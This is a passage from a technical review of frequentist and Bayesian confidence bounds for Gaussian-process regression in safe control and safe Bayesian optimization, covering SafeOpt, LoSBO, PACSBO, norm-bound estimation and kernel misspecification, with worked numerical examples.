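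The log-determinant is twice the information gain γ and depends on where the records lie. With ten records, λ = 0.01 and a kernel of variance 1, it is log 1,001 ≈ 6.9 if all the records share one input, and close to 10 · log 101 ≈ 46 if they are far apart. With R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term of β is 3.6 in the first case and 7.2 in the second. Spreading out the records increases the multiplier, but it also reduces σ_n over a larger region.

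R and λ are easy to confuse. R describes the real noise, while λ is the noise variance that the user enters into the regression. The two need not match, and Fiedler and colleagues note that the bound holds for any positive λ, although the best choice is unclear. Suppose R = 0.1 and B = 3, with a single record at the input of interest:

| λ in the regression | Multiplier β | Posterior standard deviation | Half-width of the band |
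|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.26 | 0.707 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 6.26 | 0.0995 | 0.62 |

The larger multiplier goes with the much narrower band, so multipliers from regressions with different λ are not comparable by themselves.

### The formula against the exact answer

In the one-number example with B = 3, R = 1 and λ = 1, the matrix K is the number 1 and

β = 3 + √( log 2 + 2 log 20 ) = 3 + √6.68 ≈ 5.6

At β = 5.6, the band is y/2 ± 3.95. Normal noise also allows an exact calculation. At θ = 3, the band contains θ when e lies between 3 − 1.414β and 3 + 1.414β. This has probability 95 percent when β is about 3.3, which gives the band y/2 ± 2.32. At β = 5.6, the true failure probability at θ = 3 is about one in two million, rather than one in twenty.

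Both terms contribute to the excess. The bias at θ = 3 is 1.5, while the formula allows B σ = 2.12. An allowance of 0.82 would cover the noise, but the formula gives 1.83. Part of that 1.83 keeps the bound valid at all data sizes, which is unnecessary for a single record. Fiedler and colleagues also give a bound for inputs fixed in advance and independent noise, which has no determinant. Its half-width here is 3.74, only slightly better.

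The ordinary interval y ± 1.96 is narrower than all of these and needs no B. It works because the engineer measured the only quantity of interest. A controller also visits inputs without measurements, where the data constrain g only if some assumption links its values at different inputs, as the norm bound does.

The excess also appears with whole functions. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions from an RKHS and repeated the learning 10,000 times for each, with fresh inputs and noise. With the correct kernel, the band contained the function at all 1,000 test points in every repetition, even at δ = 0.1, which allows 1,000 failures per function. They caution that a method for generating test functions can favour certain shapes, so this experiment does not test the worst case.

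### How the formula developed

Srinivas and colleagues published the first bound of this type in 2010, for noise that never exceeds a known size. In the notation used here, their multiplier is √(2B² + 300 γ log³((n+1)/δ)), where γ is the largest information gain that any n + 1 inputs could give. Readers can easily confuse this notation with theirs, which uses β for the square of the multiplier and, in the main theorem, B for the limit on the squared norm. In the one-number example, the multiplier is about 91.

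Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis (2013) already contained the ingredients of the modern formula. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, obtain it by combining a theorem and a remark from the thesis, and observe that machine-learning researchers seldom used the result and have recently rediscovered it. Two papers from 2017 instead started from an earlier bound for finite-dimensional linear models, by Abbasi-Yadkori and others, and extended it to an RKHS. One is *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), which describes the bound of Srinivas and colleagues as quite loose. The other is by Chowdhury and Gopalan, whose multiplier

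β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)) )

removes the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm. It gives about 5.9 in the one-number example. Here γ is the largest information gain that any n inputs could give, and λ has to be slightly above 1 whatever the real noise.

Fiedler and colleagues replaced this worst-case γ in 2021 with the log-determinant for the inputs actually recorded, which a computer can evaluate directly. They also wanted to allow any λ, and made an error in doing so. Their original multiplier was

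β = B + R √( log det(K_n + λ̄I) + 2 log(1/δ) ), with λ̄ = max(1, λ)

The corrected version divides R by √λ and multiplies K_n by λ̄/λ. The original bound is valid when λ is at least 1 but can be far too narrow when λ is smaller. For one record with λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the original formula gives β = 1.26 and the corrected one gives 4.26. If θ = 1 and the noise is normal, the original band contains θ in only 79 percent of data sets. Precise sensors lead to small λ like this, so a safety certificate that uses the 2021 constant needs to be recalculated.

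For λ up to 1, the corrected formula agrees with the one from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. Above 1, it has an extra term, n log λ, under the square root. With 100 records and λ = 2, the extra term is 69, which can easily exceed everything else under the root, although Fiedler, Menn and colleagues call the difference negligible in practice.

Equation 7 in the 2024 paper, which restates the thesis formula, has a misprint. The term 2 log( det(I + K_n/λ)/δ ) under the root counts the log-determinant twice. The determinant should have an exponent of one half, and the next line of the paper is correct only with that exponent. In the one-number example, the printed version gives 5.7 instead of 5.6. For ten records far apart with λ = 0.01, it increases the second term from 7.2 to 9.9. The misprint makes the band wider than necessary, so it does not endanger safety.

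### Why the two readings barely overlap

Draws from the prior have infinite norm under the usual kernels, so Bayesian and frequentist certificates cover almost none of the same functions. Driscoll's theorem, which Kanagawa and colleagues review in a generalised form, extends this result to larger spaces. If a Gaussian process has continuous draws, the probability that a draw lies in any given RKHS containing the RKHS of its kernel is either zero or one.

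Suppose the process has kernel weights v_i on its basis functions, and the larger RKHS has weights u_i on the same functions. Draws from the process lie in the larger RKHS if Σ v_i/u_i is finite, and outside it otherwise. For the kernel's own RKHS, u_i = v_i and every term is 1, so the sum is infinite and draws lie outside whenever there are infinitely many basis functions, as there are for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels.

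Among functions that match a draw's values at M inputs, the smallest squared norm is M on average. The smallest norm is therefore about 3 for 10 inputs and about 32 for 1,001 inputs. It increases without limit as the grid gets finer, so raising B does not help.

The one-number example is an exception because it has only one basis function. The norm is then |θ|, which is at most 3 with prior probability 99.7 percent. Someone who trusted that prior could set B = 3 and add 0.3 percentage points to the failure level. With infinitely many basis functions, a prior cannot be converted into a norm bound this way.

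*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), a shorter predecessor of the monograph by Kanagawa and colleagues, describes draws as rougher than RKHS functions. The difference is nevertheless small, about d/2 degrees of smoothness for Matérn kernels in d dimensions. In one dimension, draws from the Matérn prior with ν = 5/2 lie in the RKHS of the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. A user who trusted the smoother prior could therefore run the frequentist method with the rougher kernel, and a draw would have a finite norm with probability one. Because that norm varies from draw to draw, any fixed bound B would still have some probability of failing.

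Kanagawa and colleagues conclude that the modelling assumptions of the two approaches do not contradict each other. The posterior mean is the same function as a standard RKHS estimate, and under matching assumptions both analyses give the same best rate of convergence. These results concern the estimate and do not imply that a 95 percent credible band has 95 percent coverage, because the estimate can converge at the best rate while the band around it is too narrow.

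### Which reading robust control needs

Robust control starts from a fixed plant (the machine under control) and a set of models that contains it. *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (2021) explains that, with machine learning, the set need only contain the plant with a prescribed high probability over the data, and that a Gaussian-process posterior does not directly provide such a set. Fiedler and colleagues want a worst-case statement about one unknown function, and they make the same objection to the Bayesian bounds of Lederer and colleagues, which give a probability over functions instead. The review by Scampicchio and colleagues also recommends non-Bayesian bounds when an application requires robust safety guarantees in probability.

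The step from the band to safety is valid under either kind of probability, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The argument for the frequentist kind also needs the premise that the guarantee should hold for each plant, not just on average over plants. A regulator who has to approve one particular machine has good reason to accept that premise, because the credible interval's coverage fell so low at θ = 3.

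On the Bayesian side, one argument is that the RKHS is small, and Scampicchio and colleagues add that its bounds become less effective as the kernel gets smoother. For example, a friction force with a kink has an infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel, so the guarantee doesn't cover it for any value of B. However, such a force is not a draw from the Gaussian-process prior with that kernel either.

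Bayesians object that coverage ignores the data actually recorded. For example, suppose the engineer knows that |θ| is at most 3, uses the interval y ± 1.96, and records y = 5. The interval runs from 3.04 to 6.96, so it cannot contain θ, yet the method that produced it has exactly 95 percent coverage. A posterior that takes the limit on θ into account cannot produce such an interval.

Both readings therefore rely on an assumption about g that cannot be fully checked against the data. The frequentist assumption is at least definite, since the norm of g for the machine in question is either below B or not. The frequentist reading fits robust control better if an engineer can justify a value of B, because the guarantee then applies to that machine. If B is a guess, the stated 95 percent is no more reliable than the prior that the bound was meant to replace.

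Some recent work avoids the dispute by removing probability. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight deterministic bound for RKHS functions with several outputs, and illustrates it with an example based on learning a quadrotor's dynamics. If the function's norm and the size of the noise stay within their assumed limits, the band contains the function with certainty, so there is no δ to interpret. This requires a hard limit on the noise, which normally distributed noise would eventually exceed.

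## Choosing the confidence multiplier and the norm bound

The formula in the previous section gives a valid multiplier for any choice of B, R and δ. Many published experiments use a round number instead. In those papers, the probability in the theorem has no connection to the band used in the experiments.

### Round numbers in place of the theorem

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned two settings of a small quadrotor's controller through test flights. Their safety theorem adapts the bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan and requires the multiplier

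β = B + 4R √(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))

They set β to 2 in the flights. They explain that the theorem's value may be "impractically conservative" for experiments, and that a constant β roughly limits the failure probability of each trial, not of the whole series.

If the user enters the true noise variance, λ = R², a multiplier of 2 cannot give a 95 percent guarantee under the corrected formula, whatever the norm bound. The noise term is then at least √(2 log(1/δ)), which is 2.45 for δ = 0.05 even before any data arrive. At best, a multiplier of 2 gives δ = 0.135, and that requires B = 0, which allows only the zero function. The quadrotor experiment had 30 flights and a noise standard deviation twice the prior standard deviation. For δ = 0.05, the noise term alone would have reached between 2.9 and 3.6 by the end, depending on which settings the flights tested.

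The per-trial reading makes sense as a Bayesian statement. Given the data so far, the posterior probability that the next setting performs below the lower edge of the band is 2.3 percent. But over 30 flights, the union bound allows the probability of at least one such result to be as high as 68 percent. All 30 flights were safe, and settings well inside the safe region each have a risk much lower than 2.3 percent.

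Other groups also used a constant multiplier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues list a second paper from 2016 that used 2, papers from 2019 and 2021 that used 3, and one from 2022 that used 4. The theory for these algorithms again uses the bound of Srinivas and colleagues or that of Chowdhury and Gopalan. In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues also list Koller and colleagues, who promise a "δ-safe" system in their theorem, among those who chose a constant ad hoc.

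Fiedler and colleagues used their own formula to compute multipliers of 6.95 to 8.19 with the squared-exponential kernel and up to 8.53 with a Matérn kernel. These values are about twice the largest constant above and four times the most common one, but Fiedler and colleagues describe them as roughly in the range of the usual heuristics.

The published multipliers in that paper fit its corrected formula rather than the original, which was wrong. With R = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise, the original formula can raise the multiplier by at most 1.07 as δ falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, wherever the inputs lie, but the squared-exponential values rise by 1.24. The corrected formula reproduces all four of those values to within 0.01 if B = 2, R = √λ and the log-determinant is about 20.

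### What a multiplier that is too small does

Most of the experiments with constant multipliers used variants of SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 for tuning a system by trial. In a typical use, the unknown function f gives a controller's performance at each parameter setting x, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The user supplies at least one safe setting to start from and a Lipschitz constant L for f. In each round, SafeOpt computes the Gaussian-process band from the trials so far. It then adds a setting x' to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

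(lower edge of the band at x) − L · distance(x, x') ≥ h

SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might help enlarge the safe set, and tries the one where the confidence band is widest. If the band is too narrow, its lower edge can lie above the true function, and SafeOpt may then try an unsafe setting.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues first tested the band by itself. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 records, with inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and normal noise of variance 0.01. They ran the regression with the correct kernel and a multiplier of 2, then checked whether the band contained the function at every point on a fine grid over the interval from −2 to 2. On average, it failed to do so for 2,727 of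 the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

That standard deviation is close to 4,453, the maximum for a mean of 2,727, which would occur if every function failed either always or never. Most functions must therefore have failed rarely, while a minority failed nearly every time. This is probably because all the records lay between 0 and 1, but the test covered an interval four times as long. Far from the records the posterior returns to the prior, so with a prior standard deviation of 1 the band there runs from −2 to 2. A function of norm 10 can be as large as 10, and if it exceeds 2 anywhere in that area, it leaves the band in every data set, whatever the noise. The 27 percent average therefore depends heavily on how the functions were generated and is a poor guide to how often any one function fails.

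The second experiment ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10. The safety threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value, and the Lipschitz constant was 1.1 times the steepest slope. The nominal level was 99 percent in the rows with a norm bound. LoSBO, in the last row, is an algorithm by the same group and does not use a norm bound for safety. Final performance is the value at the setting the algorithm judged best, scaled so that the threshold is 0 and the true maximum is 100 percent.

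| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93 percent | 3.95 percent | 28.62 percent | 88.75 percent |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16 percent | 0.859 percent | 13.38 percent | 88.76 percent |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40 percent | 0 | 0 | 82.45 percent |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34 percent | 0 | 0 | 76.69 percent |
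| LoSBO | 0.018 percent | 0 | 0 | 90.90 percent |

The paper's text highlights 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 with the multiplier of 2, and 1,338 with B = 2.5. Both counts are for the worst function. Chance had almost no effect on either count, because the sampling error of a rate near 29 percent over 10,000 runs is less than half a percentage point.

At B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was 0.859 percent, below the nominal 1 percent, but one function failed 13 times as often as the certificate allowed. Frequentist coverage has to hold for each function, so a low average doesn't establish that the certificate is sound. The average would be the right figure only for a fleet of machines that varied like these 100 functions.

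With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe. For a single function, zero failures in 10,000 runs imply a true failure rate below about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with the 1 percent the certificate allowed. This margin also kept nearly a third of the runs from starting.

The reported successes of SafeOpt on real robots are still evidence that a constant multiplier can work. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues acknowledge these successes but point out that SafeOpt is meant for cases where no trial may fail. An engineer who finds a good constant by trial and error has already accepted some failures.

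### Why nobody can supply the norm bound

The valid multiplier requires the norm bound B, but engineers do not know the RKHS norm of a friction force or of a controller's performance. They know quantities such as the largest plausible force, or how fast it can change with speed. The norm limits both quantities, but they can't be used to calculate B, because a function can stay within those limits and still have a very large norm.

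A function's norm can depend mostly on ripples that are hard to detect. For many kernels, the squared norm is an integral over the function's frequencies that gives more weight to high ones. With a squared-exponential kernel, the weight at frequency ω grows like exp(ℓ²ω²/2). If ℓ = 0.2, a ripple with a period of 0.2 contributes about 19,000 times as much to the norm as a slow variation of the same amplitude. A ripple with a thousandth of the main signal's amplitude can therefore contribute around 19 times as much as the signal. If the signal has amplitude 1, this ripple changes the value by at most 0.001 and the slope by about 0.03, and detecting it with a sensor whose noise is 0.1 would take thousands of readings.

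Fiedler, Menn and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Several of these descriptions approach the norm from below, by finding the smallest norm among functions that match the true function's values at finitely many inputs. They require exact function values and give only lower bounds, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Most other uses of kernels avoid the problem because their theory needs only a finite norm and their algorithms never use its value. The deterministic bound that Lahr and colleagues published in 2026 still has the problem.

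The norm bound is even harder to choose in controller tuning, because performance can change abruptly where a system becomes unstable. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant a at every step. The state shrinks towards zero when a = 0.9999 but grows exponentially when a = 1.0001. A performance measure based on the distance from zero changes sharply over this tiny range of a, which implies a large norm. The unsafe region, where users avoid taking measurements, may therefore contribute most to the norm.

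Choosing a huge B to be safe stops the algorithm from exploring. Suppose the prior variance is 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and SafeOpt has one record at its starting setting. With B = 10, the multiplier is 13.7 and the half-width of the band at that setting is 1.37. The estimated performance there must exceed the threshold by at least this much before SafeOpt can certify even the nearest neighbour. The required margin is 2.36 with B = 20, and 0.20 with a constant multiplier of 2. In an example by Tokmak and colleagues, a guess of five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting it could try.

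### Estimating the norm from data

One reply is to let the data determine B. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, start from the norm of the posterior mean, which is easy to compute but tends to lie below the true norm. They train a neural network to predict the true norm from that value and from how densely the trials cover the region. As a check, the algorithm then generates q random functions that fit the recorded data to within the noise. Each is a sum of kernel bumps. The data fix some of the weights, and the algorithm draws the rest at random between −a and a, where the user chooses a. It accepts a value of B if

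B ≥ (average norm of the q functions) + (max − min) · √( log(2/δ) / 2q )

where max and min are the largest and smallest norms that such functions can have. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its expected value, then implies that B is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ.

This result assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. Under that assumption, the only remaining randomness is in how well q draws approximate the expected value. The δ is therefore a probability over the algorithm's sampling, and with a faster computer the user can make it as small as they like without learning more about the machine. The assumption depends on a and the number of bumps, which the user sets by hand. Tokmak and colleagues note that it can fail if the true norm is very large, the data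 are few and a is too small.

The estimates become tighter with more data. In three examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable *B* was 5.71 after 5 records, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. In another test, *a* was deliberately set too small for a function of norm 2. SafeOpt with an equally optimistic norm bound of 0.4 tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO stayed safe. Because the check means little with such a small *a*, this result supports the neural network's prediction, which has no guarantee.

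The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a high quantile. It assumes that, given the data, the true norm and the norms of m random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The algorithm sorts the m norms, discards the r largest and takes the next one as B (unless the neural network predicts a higher value). It chooses r as large as possible subject to

Σ_{i=0}^{r} (m choose i) γ̄^i (1 − γ̄)^{m−i} ≤ κ

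where γ̄ is the permitted probability that the true norm exceeds B (the bar distinguishes it from the information gain). With m = 1,000, γ̄ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the values in the experiments, the algorithm can discard about 78 norms. The safety theorem then states that, with confidence 1 − κ, all trials are safe with probability at least (1 − γ̄)(1 − δ). For δ = 0.01 that is 89.1 percent, held with 99 percent confidence.

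Of the three levels, κ covers the draw of the random functions, γ̄ covers the unknown function, and δ covers the training noise. Since using γ̄ means treating the unknown function as a random draw, the method needs a prior again, and Tokmak and colleagues say they are essentially in the Bayesian setting. Unlike draws from a Gaussian-process prior, which have infinite norm, their draws have finite norm because each is a sum of finitely many bumps.

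The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions with norms between 1 and 10, well within the permitted 10 percent. These functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the test supports the calculation more than the assumption. The full algorithm, which also estimates separate norms for small regions around the trials, improved controllers in six simulated tasks and on a real pendulum without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a small guessed norm often failed in the simulations.

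The estimate can never rise from one trial to the next, and the theorem applies the same γ̄ to all trials together. In general, however, γ̄ does not cover a whole series of trials. Suppose the norm is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the first bound is 0.9 and fails with probability 10 percent. If later data show that the norm is below 0.9, the next bound is 0.81, which fails in a tenth of the remaining cases. The probability that one of the two bounds fails is then 19 percent.

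The paper also uses λ inconsistently. Its multiplier is correct for a regression with λ = R, but its posterior formulas use λ = R². With R = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a single record, the noise term for that posterior should be 4.29, but the printed formula gives 0.37. A generous B can hide the shortfall, but an implementation should use the same λ in both places.

### Replacing the norm bound with a slope limit

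LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, takes the band out of the safety argument altogether. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues keep SafeOpt's way of choosing trials but change its test for safety. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a trial at x_t with recorded value y_t, the algorithm adds a setting x to the safe set if

y_t − E − L · distance(x_t, x) ≥ h

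The true value at x_t is at least y_t − E, and the function can fall by at most L times the distance between x_t and x, so f(x) ≥ h. For example, with a reading of 1.0, E = 0.1, L = 5 and h = 0.4, every setting within 0.1 of x_t is safe.

The guarantee is deterministic. If L and E are correct and the starting settings are safe, no trial is unsafe. The Gaussian process still guides the search, but a wrong kernel or multiplier can only slow it down. The constant multiplier of 2 used in the LoSBO experiments therefore doesn't compromise safety.

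LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the comparison above, almost always started, and reached a higher final performance than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Both algorithms had privileged information, since the experimenters calculated L from the true function and also gave SafeOpt the true norm. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. Its designers suspect that it could explore badly in unusual cases, although they never saw this happen.

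Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are also unknown in practice, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. The objection is fair if the data are the only source, because measuring a slope requires trials that already have to be safe. But engineers can also get L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests. Neither source has so far produced a norm bound. A slope limit is also much less sensitive than a norm bound to details that nobody can measure. The small ripple that raised the norm about 19-fold adds only 0.03 to the slope. Near a stability boundary, both the slope and the norm become large, and LoSBO then has to move in very small steps.

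When the noise is normal, the noise limit is the weaker of the two assumptions, because normal noise has no upper limit. An engineer could set E to four standard deviations. Only readings that are too high can make the certificate wrong, and the probability that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E is about 0.06 percent. The certificate then has a failure level again, which is a probability over the training noise alone.

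## Errors in the kernel and in the noise model

A norm bound B is meaningful only for a particular kernel, and the constant R only for a particular kind of noise. If the user gets the kernel or the noise model wrong, the formula still gives a multiplier for a nominal 95 percent certificate, but the true coverage can be far lower.

### A length scale that is too long

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong length scale by repeating their coverage experiment, again with 50 random functions and 10,000 data sets for each. They drew the functions from the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.2 but used ℓ = 0.5 in the regression.

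| δ | Failures allowed per function | Functions that failed more often | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 of 50 | 6.11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6 of 50 | 6.64 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 12 of 50 | 7.11 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 13 of 50 | 7.54 |

The count rises down the table because the allowance shrinks by a factor of 1,000 while the multiplier grows by only 23 percent. The first row is the strongest evidence, since chance cannot explain more than 1,000 failures when the same bound never failed with the correct kernel. The last row is weaker evidence because two failures are enough for a function to be counted as exceeding the allowance, and a function with a true failure rate of exactly 0.0001 would fail at least twice about 26 percent of the time.

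These failures appeared only when Fiedler and colleagues built the test functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS. No function exceeded its allowance when they used the more common method of adding up kernel functions, so a test using only that method would have missed the problem.

In the opposite case, where the regression used too short a length scale (0.2 for functions with length scale 0.5), the band contained the function in every repetition.

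The asymmetry arises because the RKHS for ℓ = 0.2 contains the RKHS for ℓ = 0.5, but not vice versa. The squared norm weights each frequency ω in proportion to exp(ℓ²ω²/2)/ℓ. Moving from ℓ = 0.2 to ℓ = 0.5 multiplies that weight by 0.4 · exp(0.105 ω²), which grows without limit as ω increases. A ripple with period 0.5 contributes about six million times as much to the squared norm under the longer length scale. A function with norm 2 under the true kernel can therefore have an enormous or infinite norm under the kernel used in the regression, which makes the bound B = 2 false.

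In the safe direction the factor is 2.5 · exp(−0.105 ω²), which never exceeds 2.5, so the norm grows by a factor of at most √2.5 ≈ 1.58. Fiedler and colleagues state that their guarantee holds unchanged in this direction if B is valid for the true kernel. Their proof requires that the norm not grow at all, but it can grow when the two kernels have equal variance. For example, a single kernel bump with ℓ = 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel and about 1.36 under the kernel with ℓ = 0.2. A careful user would check B against the kernel used in the regression, or multiply it by (true ℓ / assumed ℓ)^(d/2). For the same two length scales in six dimensions, this multiplier is 15.6.

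Fiedler and colleagues also prove a bound for the harmful direction. It requires a number ε̃ such that the two kernels never differ by more than ε̃. The band gets a larger multiplier, a larger standard deviation and an extra term proportional to the size of the recorded values. In a repeat of the experiment, this band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was between 72 and 77. A function of norm 2, as in their illustrated example, never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so a band this wide is useless for control. One cause is that kernels with maximum 1 and length scales 0.2 and 0.5 differ by up to 0.59. The theorem is more useful when the error in the kernel is small.

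### Hyperparameters fitted to the same data

Engineers rarely know the length scale, so they usually pick the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the recorded values under the prior and the noise model. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) describes a controller that keeps a system inside a safe set with a stated probability. The theorem assumes a known kernel and a known norm bound. According to the paper, users typically fit the kernel's constants by marginal likelihood and then hold them fixed when computing the bounds.

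Fitting the kernel to the same data invalidates both interpretations of the probability. A Bayesian posterior assumes that the user chose the prior before seeing the data. The frequentist theorem fixes the kernel and the norm bound B before the noise is drawn, but a fitted kernel depends on the noise, and so does the norm of g under that kernel. If the noise happens to make the function look smoother than it is, the fit returns a long length scale, which makes the band narrow when the data are misleading.

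The one-number example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the prior variance is an unknown a instead of 1. The measurement y then has variance 1 + a, and the likelihood is highest at a = y² − 1 if |y| is above 1, and at a = 0 otherwise. With a = 0, the "95 percent interval" is the single point 0. At θ = 1 this happens in 48 percent of data sets, and the total coverage is 45 percent, compared with 96 percent for the fixed prior. Coverage averaged over the prior also falls well below 95 percent, because the interval is a single point in 52 percent of cases when θ comes from the prior with variance 1. More data would make this much rarer, but small data sets are common in control.

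More data do not solve the problem in general, because coverage with a fitted squared-exponential kernel tends to zero for many functions. Hadji and Szabó also recall that no method, Bayesian or not, can give confidence sets that are as small as possible at each level of smoothness and still cover every function at those levels. A method that adapts to the data therefore needs a further assumption about the function, such as the polished tail condition.

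### A confidence region for the length scales

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, replace the single fitted value with a range. They put a prior on the length scales, called a hyperprior, and assume that nature first draws the length scales from it and then draws the function from the corresponding Gaussian process. The method has three steps:

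1. Compute the posterior distribution of the length scales, which is proportional to the marginal likelihood times the hyperprior.
2. Choose a lower value ℓ'_i and an upper value ℓ''_i for each input coordinate, so that the resulting box holds at least 1 − ρ of the posterior probability.
3. Use the posterior standard deviation for the shortest length scales, with the multiplier

β = c · ( β₀ + 2‖y‖/√λ ), with c = √( Π ℓ''_i / ℓ'_i )

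Here β₀ is the largest multiplier that any length scale in the box would require if that length scale were known. The factor c accounts for how the standard deviation varies across the box, and the term with ‖y‖ accounts for how the posterior mean varies. The resulting band contains the bands for all length scales in the box.

The guarantee holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), where δ is the failure level for known length scales. This is a joint posterior probability over the function and its length scales. Setting both levels to 0.05 gives 90.25 percent, and a 95 percent claim needs about 0.025 for each. The guarantee does not give coverage for one fixed function. Capone and colleagues see no direct frequentist counterpart, because a fixed function has no distribution over length scales, and they consider this a strong argument for the Bayesian view. A regulator might reply that the method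 moves the questionable assumption from the length scale to the hyperprior.

The multiplier in the theorem is very large. With one length scale between 0.1 and 0.4, and 50 records of typical size 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, c = 2 and 2‖y‖/√λ = 141, so the multiplier rises from β₀ = 4.45 to 292. Capone and colleagues suggest using a smaller value for the ‖y‖ term if the posterior means differ little across the box.

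In their experiments they set the multiplier by hand to √2, or 1.41. (They write β for its square, so the paper gives the value as 2.) They then counted how often measurements held back for testing fell outside the band:

| Data set | Training records | Range of length scales | Single fitted value | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19 percent | 41 percent | 36 percent |
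| Boston house prices | 450 | 35 percent | 48 percent | 44 percent |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide | 50 | 0 | 11 percent | 0 |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8 percent | 98 percent | 76 percent |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 1 percent | 97 percent | not computed |

If the model were correct, about 16 percent of function values would lie outside a band of this width at any one input. The fitted model's band misses 98 percent on the robot arm, which is a severe failure, and using the range of length scales largely corrects it. On the larger Boston data set the corrected band still misses 35 percent, although some of those misses may come from noise in the test measurements. The comparison supports using short length scales, but it does not test the guarantee of (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), because the multiplier did not come from the theorem and the misses were counted at single inputs, not over a whole region.

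Capone and colleagues also simulated a one-link robot arm with motor dynamics, using ten training records. Their controller reached the required tracking accuracy, but controllers based on the other two methods did not. Their theorem multiplies the probabilities for all the learned functions, so with three functions and both levels at 0.05, the guaranteed probability would be 73.5 percent.

### A prior used only for averaging

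Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, use a prior that may be arbitrarily wrong and obtain a guarantee whose probability is over the noise alone. For each candidate function f they compute the ratio

R_n(f) = (prior density of f) / (posterior density of f)

which equals the average of L_n(h)/L_n(f) over functions h drawn from the prior, where L_n is the likelihood of the n records. For the true function, this ratio has mean 1 at every data size, because each new record multiplies it by a likelihood ratio with mean 1. By a version of Markov's inequality for sequences, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence set consists of all functions with a ratio below 1/δ, or 20 for a 95 percent claim. The true function does not have to resemble a draw from the prior. A poor prior only makes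 the set larger.

In the one-number example, the set works out to

y ± √(6.68 + y²/2)

This interval is centred on y, so the prior no longer shifts it towards zero. It covers θ in at least 99.5 percent of data sets for every value of θ, whereas the credible interval covered θ = 3 in only 41 percent. However, it is wider, with a half-width of 3.34 at y = 3, compared with 1.39 for the credible interval.

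For whole functions, the method still needs an assumption linking the values of f at different inputs. Neiswanger and Ramdas therefore restrict f to a class of functions that the user must choose, for example by bounding its norm or slope. In their simulations they do this indirectly, by making the variance of the prior in the numerator 1 percent larger. Before any data arrive, this allows values up to 24.6 prior standard deviations from zero. The strict guarantee applies without the extra 1 percent, so the simulated bands depend partly on judgement.

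Their main simulation used a function drawn with length scale 1 and learned with length scale 3. The ordinary 95 percent band was narrow and wrong after three records, and it stayed wrong as more were added. The new band started very wide and narrowed as records accumulated, but it still contained the function.

The method also assumes normal noise with a known variance. When Neiswanger and Ramdas made the real noise twice as large as assumed, the band began to fail. They suggest raising the ratio to a power below one, such as 0.75, which is the same as raising the threshold from 20 to about 54. In the one-number example, doubling the noise lowers the worst coverage from 99.5 to 90 percent, and the higher threshold brings it back only to 93 percent. The existing proof covers the higher threshold only when the noise model is right, so robustness to wrong noise has been shown only empirically.

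### The noise variance and the constant R

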